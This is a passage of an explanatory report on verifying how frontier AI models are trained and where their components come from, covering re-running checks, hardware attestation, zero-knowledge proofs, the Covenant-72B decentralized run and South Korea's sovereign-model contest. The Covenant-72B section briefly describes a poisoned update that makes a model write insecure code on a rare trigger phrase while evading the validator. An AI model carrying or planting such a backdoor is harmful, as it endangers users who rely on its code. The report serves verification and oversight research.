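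Interpreting the traffic is harder than collecting it. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, has no stable public format for the data it sends. The order of the bytes depends on its settings, and machines that pass data around a ring send partial sums instead of complete gradients. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list translating those bytes back into training quantities as an open problem. They also call for an open, auditable tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. A network tap would still miss the traffic between chips inside a single server. DiLoCo should be easier to monitor because its exchanges are much rarer.

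Baker and colleagues consider taps one of the better options for chips already in use, because operators could add some versions to existing equipment. But the most secure versions would require redesigning the hardware around the chips.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumes that the inspector can observe all the links, so in a run with several owners, the inspector needs permission to tap every link. They leave open how to reconcile records from taps controlled by different parties, how to allow for clocks that disagree, and how to handle a site that submits false hashes.

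### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector can check a frontier training run by repeating some short segments and comparing the results with the developer's saved checkpoints. This avoids repeating the entire run, which would cost as much as the original. Researchers introduced the idea in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", and Shavit turned it into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs.

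In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer which transcript accounts for each snapshot. They then rerun part of the training to check whether the transcript leads to those weights. The snapshots tie the developer's account to physical chips, which a transcript alone could not do. Shavit presented this as a high-level design, and three years later Ansari still rates proof-of-training methods as needing research and development.

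*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights. It proposes two checks. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, so it cannot search for a convenient one afterwards. Second, the inspector tests whether a checkpoint does unusually well on text the developer says it has just trained on. Models temporarily overfit to recent training text, so a checkpoint that doesn't show this effect casts doubt on the developer's record.

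Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. But in *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods lack rigorous security guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks. Both assessments can be right, because a method that catches every known attack may still miss a new one.

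*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of re-running:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the starting weights and training state, the list of batches, and the final weights.
2. After each pass through the data, it publishes a hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass.
3. A random number that did not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects the segments to check.
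4. The developer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.
5. The inspector re-runs each selected segment and measures how far the result lands from the recorded final weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The order is essential. A developer that knew the selection before publishing the hash could do honest work on those segments alone.

Storage can be expensive. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so at 4 bytes per number a full checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes about 1.2 terabytes. Ten thousand of them would take 12 petabytes. The deletions in *SciCheck* reduce this, but they happen once per pass through the data, and frontier developers typically go through most of their pre-training text only about once. They would therefore have to publish hashes more often to save much space. They could also save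 fewer checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026) has an adjustable interval between checkpoints, and a longer one lowers the cost but makes the checks less fine-grained. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reconstructs missing checkpoints from nearby ones when an inspector needs them.

Re-running segments also takes a lot of computing. Checking 300 segments out of 10,000 requires about 3% of the original computing. For the run with 50,000 chips, that is 2.7 days on the developer's whole cluster, or 135 days on a separate cluster of 1,000 such chips. The developer would also have to trust whoever runs the separate cluster with its weights and data.

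How well the method works with several owners depends on how the sites train together. In data-parallel training, every step averages the gradients from all sites, so the inspector needs everyone's data to repeat even one step. If seven of the eight owners cooperate, the inspector can compute their gradients and, at least in principle, find the missing one by subtraction:

g₈ = 8g − (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇)

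But this does not recover the eighth site's text, so one uncooperative owner can prevent a full check of every step. With DiLoCo, the inspector can re-run one site's round using only that site's records and the shared starting weights, so a refusal affects only the site whose owner refuses.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

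1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a training run's segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false segment. A longer run with the same share of false segments doesn't need more checks, which is why sampling is attractive.

Sampling is much less likely to catch small violations. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and getting back to 95% takes about 3,000. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a developer that misreported a large part of its training, but poor at finding the few segments in which it used a forbidden dataset. These figures also depend on re-running always exposing a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%.

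Closed sites are a more serious problem. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments, divided equally among the eight sites, and all 100 false ones are at a single site. If the inspector can check every site, 300 checks spread evenly have about a 95% chance of finding a false segment. If the inspector can neither enter the site with the false segments nor obtain its records, the chance is zero, even if the inspector re-runs all 8,750 segments at the other seven sites.

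A high detection rate for a training run as a whole means little unless the inspector has access to every site. A single agreement can provide that access if all the sites have the same owner, but if there are eight owners, the inspector needs eight agreements. The inspector should preferably get them before training starts, because an owner that has not promised to keep checkpoints may not have any.

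### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Two chips can perform the same calculation correctly and get slightly different results. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01.

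AI chips split large sums among thousands of parallel units, and chips with different designs split them differently, so their results are rounded differently. These differences are tiny at first, but they can build up because every training step starts from the result of the previous one. An inspector has to decide whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from cheating.

One solution is to accept small differences, as *SciCheck* does by measuring them relative to how far the weights moved. The tolerance must be wide enough to allow for ordinary hardware differences, so a dishonest developer may be able to hide a change within it. *OVIG* reduces this problem by keeping everything except the device the same when it repeats an interval of training.

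Arun and colleagues instead make every chip add numbers in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, gives bit-for-bit identical results on different Nvidia GPUs, but fixing the order slows training. With RepOps, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer to train on a 40 GB A100 GPU and almost five times as long on the smaller T4. The library also supports only one GPU per set-up and only 32-bit precision, whereas frontier developers use many thousands of chips and mostly lower precision.

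A rival method, which Arun and colleagues attribute to Srivastava and others, calculates at higher precision, rounds the result, and records certain rounding decisions so that another machine can copy them. It slows training by only 20–40%. Arun and colleagues object to the size of the record, which is 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the record grew in proportion to the model, 100,000 steps with 100 billion parameters would produce about 120 terabytes, which a frontier developer could easily store. Their more serious objection is that the method assumes hardware differences affect only the extra digits, and nothing guarantees this.

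Exact repetition adds less overhead if the inspector uses the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead is much larger when a developer splits individual layers over several chips, because the available settings for exact repetition then reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%. If each owner contributes a different type of chip, the inspector may need a matching machine for every type.

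Undetected chip errors also complicate exact repetition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they occur about once per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000. An honest developer will therefore fail some exact checks, and a developer that deliberately changed the training could try to blame hardware faults.

### Hardware attestation

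The methods so far require the inspector to repeat or observe the work. With hardware attestation, a secure component in the machine signs a statement about which software ran and which files went in and came out.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security. Their system, AICert, uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already have. At start-up the module records hashes of the firmware and important system files, so any later alteration would show. AICert then links the training code and data to the finished weights in a signed certificate. An inspector who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate, without repeating any training.

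AICert covers only fine-tuning, as a stand-in for a full training run. It needed publicly available data and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet published their description. Attestation can show that the developer used a particular file, but not whether the file was licensed or contained deliberately corrupted examples.

A trusted execution environment goes further by isolating a computation from the machine's owner. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* does its re-running check inside such an environment, which addresses the developer's reluctance to show its weights to an inspector. Nvidia's H100 has a version for AI work. According to Ansari, it did not yet support jobs on several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari therefore considers the technology better suited to small, well-defined checks than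 to full frontier runs. Caution is also warranted because researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's older environment.

If site A's certificate gives the same hash for its final weights as site B's gives for its starting weights, an inspector can follow the model from A to B without seeing it. But each of the model's owners physically controls its own machines and could try to tamper with them, and all the owners have to trust the chip maker. Companies that already buy from Nvidia may accept this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it would not be acceptable between states. They estimate that developing and installing purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

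### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector confirm that a computation is correct without seeing its private inputs. In theory this is ideal for rivals, because each site could prove that it trained as agreed without showing anyone its data or weights.

The obstacle to such proofs is the amount of computation they need. Arun and colleagues report that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation being proved. Baker and colleagues estimate about 500,000 times for training. At that rate, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take more than 120,000 years. Existing proof systems also use exact integers, while AI chips round their results, so the systems prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

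Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this work by proving only random samples of the training calculations. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design. During training, its chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The inspector then picks a step and some entries in its calculations. The developer repeats that step and supplies a proof that the entries match the hashes and that the arithmetic is correct, including the rounding.

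The chance of missing an error follows the same formula as for segments. If 4,605 entries are checked, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all entries is about 10⁻²⁰. The developer can also commit in advance to a maximum amount of computing, and the proofs will fail if the running total exceeds it.

They estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million run and that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months. But the scheme is still a blueprint, so the paper's title overstates what it establishes. Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that computes gradients, in the number format that GPUs use. No one has demonstrated this for a full language model, and their target is a model with only a million parameters.

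The proposal also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training at several data centres, all of which are now common at the frontier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it could be extended to these without a new design. But extending it to sites with different owners would need a way to combine each site's evidence, which the proposal does not yet provide.

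### Refereed recomputation

In Verde, a system that Arun and colleagues built, a client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their results agree, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with very little computing power can determine who is wrong.

Two companies might each run 8,000 training steps and end up with different weights. Both saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, and they send the hashes to a referee, who finds the last pair that matches, say at step 4,800. Both companies repeat the next 400 steps, now saving every 20, and the referee again finds the last match. One more round narrows the disagreement to a single step. The companies then hash every operation within that step, and the referee repeats only the first operation whose hashes differ.

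The search requires little extra computation or storage. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a company repeats less than 6% of its work. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing the checkpoints' weights takes a few hundred gigabytes.

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one of the companies is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, the referee sees no disagreement and accepts a false result. Arun and colleagues warn that companies might collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent from the same data centre.

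The method also requires at least two complete training runs, which rules it out for most frontier models. A consortium could use it on a sample, with a second member repeating some of the first member's segments and a referee settling any dispute. Members with competing interests would have some reason to report one another's errors. But they would have to share the relevant weights and data and reproduce results exactly on different hardware, which RepOps does not yet support for jobs on several GPUs.

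### Covenant-72B: training with strangers

Covenant-72B shows that participants can train a large model together without having to trust one another. Volunteers and paid contributors around the world trained the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could join without approval. At least 70 participants took part during the run, and on average 16.9 contributed to each round. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

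Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly one-eightieth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. This is a substantial achievement for training over the internet, but the model is far from the frontier.

The participants used a variant of DiLoCo with rounds of 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, after which each uploaded a heavily compressed update. A program called a validator decided which updates to include, using a scoring system called Gauntlet. For a sample of text D, it calculated

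score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the model's error on that text, θ the current weights, Δ the participant's update and β a scaling factor. A positive score means that the update made the model better at predicting the text. The validator scored only some participants in each round and kept a ranking over time, because individual scores were noisy.

It also had to detect people who copied someone else's update. The system assigned each participant text to train on, and the validator compared the update's improvement on that text with its improvement on random text. Training on the assigned text should help more on that text, so an update that helped more on random text received a negative score. The system also checked for late uploads and outdated copies of the model, and rescaled the updates so that a single very large one could not dominate the average.

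On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and about 7.5 of those updates were left out. An update could be left out without its sender having cheated, because the organisers capped each round at 20 contributors and kept extra participants available to replace anyone who left.

A good score is evidence that an update was useful, but it reveals little about the data used to produce it. A participant could train on other data in addition to the assigned text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, treat this freedom as an advantage because participants may find better data or settings than the organisers prescribed. In their earlier run, with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, participants who processed more data tended to score higher.

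This freedom also makes it difficult to check participants by re-running their work, because there is no single correct result to compare with. Compression makes it harder still, because each participant sends only the largest changes and carries the rest over to the next round. To reproduce an update, an inspector would also need the carried-over changes, which stay on the participant's machines.

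The scores also can't reveal intent. An update could slightly improve the model on ordinary text while teaching it to write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. The validator tests ordinary text, so it would detect only the improvement. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their system could miss malicious behaviour, and the protections they describe mainly address useless, copied or oversized updates.

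Covenant-72B is still easier to investigate than most commercial models. Participants uploaded their updates to storage that others on the network could read, and the organisers released intermediate checkpoints. An outsider can therefore study how the model changed over time. Linking a suspicious change to a person would be harder, because the blockchain records only participants' ID numbers, and a number can pass from one participant to another.

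### Two plans for combining the methods

No single method covers everything an inspector needs to know, so researchers have studied ways to combine them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers for checking agreements between states. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use, together with re-running computations on a trusted cluster. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses.

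The human layers need little new technology and could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they keep quiet. A training run with several owners involves more people who might speak up, although each may know about only one site. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for tamper-proof server enclosures, small clusters that both sides can secure, pilot programmes with companies, and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems.

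In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine which of the agreements that states might want to make could be verified. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Baker and colleagues concentrate on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, though they include hidden, decentralised collections of chips among the things to look for. If training over ordinary network links keeps improving, Harack and colleagues' assumption will be the safer one for planning.

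Harack and colleagues conclude that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by all parties, where they could run confidential checks. The shared data centre resembles the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues want. Both plans therefore require rivals to trust a facility with their most valuable files.

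They are more optimistic about projects in which states pool their resources. They consider these projects verifiable already, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. The same may be true of companies in a consortium. Such information helps members check on one another, but an outsider would still need access to the evidence.

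Baker and colleagues do not put a date on their overall plan. The available estimates for other parts of the work vary widely:

| Goal | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for zero-knowledge checks of dense pre-training | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules on computing in data centres | 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| On-chip operation counters in widespread use | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari, adding development and adoption |
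| Purpose-built verification chips | 6 to 10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

The shortest estimate covers the least, because it leaves out training at several sites. All four estimates depend on sustained funding and the cooperation of chip makers or developers, and some of the chips in use today would need replacing.

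## How can an inspector tell where a component came from?

To find out where part of a finished model came from, an inspector can compare its weights with those of other models or consult records that the supplier and developer made as they worked. In January 2026, South Korea's government needed both kinds of evidence after outsiders claimed that teams in a state-funded AI contest had built on Chinese models.

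### A contest for home-grown models

The government announced the contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), 15 consortia applied and the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government subsidised their chips, data and recruitment, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left.

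The entrants had to build their models "from scratch". Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은* reproduces the call for proposals, which defined an independent model as a domestic one whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training. A derivative of a foreign model, such as a fine-tuned version, did not qualify, and the model had to be free of licensing issues with other companies.

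This definition does not specify how to treat a team that trains its own language model but attaches someone else's image encoder. About a week before the first elimination, a ministry official told Asia Business Daily (*Naver Cloud*) that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage, a start-up in Seoul, entered a model called Solar Open 100B. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, compared it with GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, he reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters and suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned the Chinese model.

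Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if the lists are long, unrelated and scattered evenly around zero. But LayerNorm parameters are not scattered around zero, because they are scaling factors that keep the numbers passing through a network within a workable range, and developers normally start them all at 1. Two unrelated models therefore begin training with a LayerNorm cosine of exactly 1, which falls only if training changes their parameters differently.

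The Pearson correlation removes this problem by subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine. Take these two lists:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

Both lists have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The products of their matching entries add up to 4.00 and the squares in each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. After subtracting 1 from every entry, the products are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero. The correlation is therefore 0, even though the lists look nearly identical by cosine.

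The same thing happens with long lists of unrelated numbers. If both have average μ and standard deviation σ, their cosine will be close to

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

which is again 0.99 for an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.18 gives about 0.968, the value that Ko reported. His figure is thus what one would expect from two unrelated models whose LayerNorm parameters vary by about 18% around their average. To make it count as evidence of copying, he would have had to show that other pairs of independently trained models score much lower.

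Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, made much the same objection, saying that these parameters are naturally similar in models that share the transformer architecture. Upstage also calculated Pearson correlations. KoreaTechDesk reports that they showed no overlap in what the two models had learned, but gives no values.

According to the same article, only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched those of the Chinese model. This figure may be the share of the model that Ko compared. In a model with 100 billion parameters, 0.0004% is 400,000, and a network with 48 layers, two LayerNorm lists per layer and 4,096 numbers per list would have about 393,000 LayerNorm parameters. The figure can hardly be a count of identical numbers, because two unrelated models stored at 16 bits per number would match more often than that by chance. If Ko compared only the LayerNorm parameters, the accusation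 rested on a tiny and unusually uninformative part of the model.

Upstage's best evidence was its training history. At a public session in Seoul on 2 January, Kim presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves from what he said were three months of training. The start of a loss curve can indicate whether a model was trained from scratch. A model with random weights predicts the next token no better than chance, so its loss is about the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or 12.2 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Loss starts far lower if the model is built on another company's trained weights. Upstage's loss began high and fell gradually, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose.

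Upstage produced all of these records itself, and a loss curve is easy to invent. A long series of checkpoints is much harder to fake, because an inspector can re-run the training between them. KoreaTechDesk does not mention anyone doing this at the session. The ministry had one independent point of comparison, because the government programme had allocated the chips Upstage trained on.

Asia Business Daily reported that Ko apologised after the session, which had revealed errors in his statistical interpretation. The evidence supports Upstage's claim that it started from random weights. It is much weaker evidence about whether the training text included another model's answers, since distillation can also start from random weights.

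### Naver's encoder

The next allegation concerned Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. Asia Business Daily reported that the model's image encoder closely resembled one from Alibaba's Qwen models, and that this time both the cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation were high.

That is much stronger evidence than a high cosine alone. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Even a correlation of 0.05 would be fifty times the typical size and very hard to explain by chance. In any case, Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder, and the remaining dispute was over whether the encoder disqualified the model.

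Naver argued that the encoder was a replaceable part. It compared its language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, and said it had its own vision technology but had chosen a proven module for stability. Digital Today reported that Naver also regarded a different model, the smaller HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni, as its main entry.

Critics replied that the encoder does part of the interpreting, because it determines which visual information reaches the language model and how strongly. Industry sources told Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. That seems too high, because it would be nearly 4 billion parameters, whereas the image encoder that Naver later trained for itself has about 637 million.

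Naver announced that encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026). The company says it trained the encoder from fully random weights on about 30 billion samples of images paired with Korean and English text. This supports Naver's claim that it could build a replacement, although it announced the encoder five months after the decision and used it in a model with only 4 billion parameters. Replacing an encoder also requires further training of the connector and the language model, because both have learned to work with the old encoder's output.

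### The ministry's decision

The ministry announced the results on 15 January. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. Naver scored in the top four, so on points alone it would have advanced and only NC AI would have been eliminated. But the ministry had also analysed each model's originality, and it eliminated Naver on that ground.

The originality analysis consisted of technical, policy and ethical tests, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The technical test required a team to train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools. The policy test required that no outside licence limit Korean control of the model, and the ethical test required transparency and compliance with open-source licences. Ten external experts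 reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs.

The ministry objected that Naver had not trained its encoders from newly initialised weights. It found no licensing problem with them. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said that a team could use an existing open model only if it completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with data it had secured independently.

A team often cannot say what data produced weights it took from another company, but it can if it copies only the architecture and trains new weights from scratch.

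The evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom, but only for how they had credited the work they drew on, and both teams advanced. According to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the experts broadly saw the crediting problem as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect that should decide whether a team passed.

The ministry's account of Naver's offence at the same briefing is hard to reconcile with the company's own documents. The ministry said that developers commonly use external encoders, and that the problem was Naver's use of the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. But Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), says that the image encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks, cultural references and script. Digital Today's *government to add one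 elite team in homegrown foundation model project* also reports that Naver had fine-tuned some of the weights.

The two sides may have been referring to different documents, since the ministry mentioned video and audio encoders, whereas the architecture in Naver's report handles only text and visual input. It is easy to check whether the image encoder stayed frozen by comparing the weights, which both companies have published. Apart from any rounding when Naver converted the file, the weights would be identical only if the encoder had not been trained further.

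The answer affects the ministry's reasoning more than its decision. If the offence was using frozen weights, a fine-tuned encoder might have been acceptable. But Ryu also said that a team must reset the weights before training, and under that rule fine-tuning Alibaba's encoder is a violation, as is copying it. Only this second version of the rule clearly disqualifies the model in Naver's report.

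There was also a dispute about fairness. Kan and colleagues say that the government settled its rule on auxiliary components only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry replied that the notice and briefing sessions had given teams enough information, and that Naver had never asked about its encoders. The ministry disregarded Naver's explanation because it arrived too late. Most of the experts whom Weekly Kyunghyang interviewed thought the decision fitted the published criteria. That reading is reasonable because the rule covered everything "from design to pre-training", but naming the components in the rule would have avoided the dispute. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

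### What later rounds changed

The ministry opened a call for a replacement team on 23 January and said it planned to strengthen the originality criterion in the expert review, according to Asia Business Daily's *One More Elite Team to Be Recruited for 'Independent AI Foundation Model'*. Four days later a senior official said applicants could use open models but had to show their own ability from design through pre-training, with evidence such as loss logs, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *[The National AI Team Trapped by the Independence Dilemma] "Reference Allowed*. ZDNet Korea's *[독자 AI 재도전] 4파전 복원 나선 정부...2차 평가 승부처는 글로벌·독자성* described the central test for the second round as whether a team had reset the weights and trained them itself.

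In January the ministry had also discussed scoring teams by how much of the training they had done, but the second round seems to have used a simpler system. According to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, the experts checked for a minimum standard of originality while marking. Their 35 marks were for development strategy and technology (10), results and plans (10), and expected impact (15), with no separate marks for originality.

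The August results suggest that going well beyond the minimum brought little advantage. Motif Technologies, the replacement team, had developed its own architecture and tokenizer. It scored highest on the main international benchmark and received high marks for technical independence, but the ministry eliminated it, mainly because of weak usability, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced, and the ministry plans to choose the final two in early 2027, as Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports.

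Motif's chief executive had argued months earlier that training a model from scratch is not enough to prove it independent. In ZDNet Korea's *외부 칩·OS 쓴 삼성폰도 독자 제품…AI 독자성, '기여도'에 달렸다* (2026), he imagined a team that copies the design of Meta's Llama 3 exactly and trains it again from random weights. The result would pass a test of where the weights came from, but he doubted that anyone would call it an independent Korean model. An inspector therefore needs to know whether a rule concerns the origin of the weights or of the design, because evidence of one does not establish the other.

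### Tracing a model after further training

Naver's encoder was easy to identify because its weights were still close to the original's. Further training weakens the resemblance, but removing it can take a great deal of training.

Suppose training adds a change to every weight, and the changes are unrelated to the original values. If s is the standard deviation of the changes divided by that of the original weights, the correlation between the old and new weights will be about

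1 / √(1 + s²)

| Size of the changes relative to the original weights (s) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.71 |
| 300% | 0.32 |

Even in the last row, where the changes are three times as large as the original weights, the correlation is far above the roughly 0.001 typical of unrelated lists of a million numbers. Real changes are not random in this way, but the calculation shows why ordinary fine-tuning seldom hides a model's origin. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023) found that the overall direction of a language model's weights hardly changed during continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

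Deliberate disguise is a bigger threat. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so a developer can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. A position-by-position comparison may then give a correlation near zero between a model and its shuffled copy. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence if the developer had a reason to hide something. This applies to Upstage's correlations too, which makes the company's training records more important.

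*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that uses the arbitrary order of the units to check whether two models are independent. If the models started from separate random weights, the order of the units in one should be unrelated to the order in the other. The tester measures how similar the models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the original order gives a better match than all of 999 shuffles.

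Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. They developed a second test that compares how the models' internal units respond to text. It still works if someone has shuffled the units or retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact error probability. It can also identify which parts of one model came from another, which an inspector needs to know when only an encoder or a few layers are in question.

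These tests require both models' weights, but an outsider has only the outputs of a closed model such as Cursor's Composer 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only outputs. The test measures how often two models give the same output for the same prompts, and compares that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, it found 80–90% of the pairs in which one model was descended from the other, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were correct.

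With those error rates, 5 to 10 of every 100 accusations would be false, and the test would miss 10–20% of the true descendants. That accuracy justifies asking a developer for its training logs, but not disqualifying the developer. The tested models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a developer that knows about the test can train its model to answer differently.

### Records made in advance

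If an encoder's supplier and the integrator had kept good records, an inspector could use them to trace its origin instead of inferring it from statistics. Software companies use several kinds of record to track code from its author to the finished program, and developers have begun to adapt them to AI.

The simplest way to check where a component came from is to compare file hashes. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so a downloaded encoder whose hash matches the one the supplier published is the supplier's file. But someone who can replace the encoder on a website may also be able to replace the published hash.

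An inspector can use a digital signature to check who supplied a component. The supplier signs the component's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For a model with many files, the supplier can list all the hashes in one document and sign that. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an identity such as an email account and records the signing in a public log.

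A build attestation describes how someone made a file. It contains the hash of the output and a signed statement of the inputs, the software and the system that did the work. In a framework called in-toto, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files, so an inspector can link each step to the next.

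SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust a record of how software was built. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 requires the service to protect its signing keys from the people whose software it builds. These levels suit ordinary software, which a separate service can often build in minutes. But a frontier developer may train a model for months on machines it operates itself, so the build service's signature could be just another claim by the developer.

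An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. It can give each component's supplier, version, hash and licence, and name the datasets and the model the developer started from. Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, gained fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024.

### Following one encoder

Suppose a supplier trains an image encoder and an integrator builds it into a language model. With all of these records in place, the encoder's history would look like this:

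1. The supplier hashes the encoder's files and signs the list of hashes.
2. It also signs an attestation that names the training code, the hashes of the datasets and the starting weights. If it started from random weights, it records the random seed.
3. The integrator downloads the encoder, recalculates the hashes and checks the supplier's signature.
4. The integrator trains a connector between the encoder and its language model. Its own attestation lists the encoder's hash among the inputs and the combined model's hash as the output.
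5. It signs the combined model and publishes a bill of materials with an entry for the encoder.
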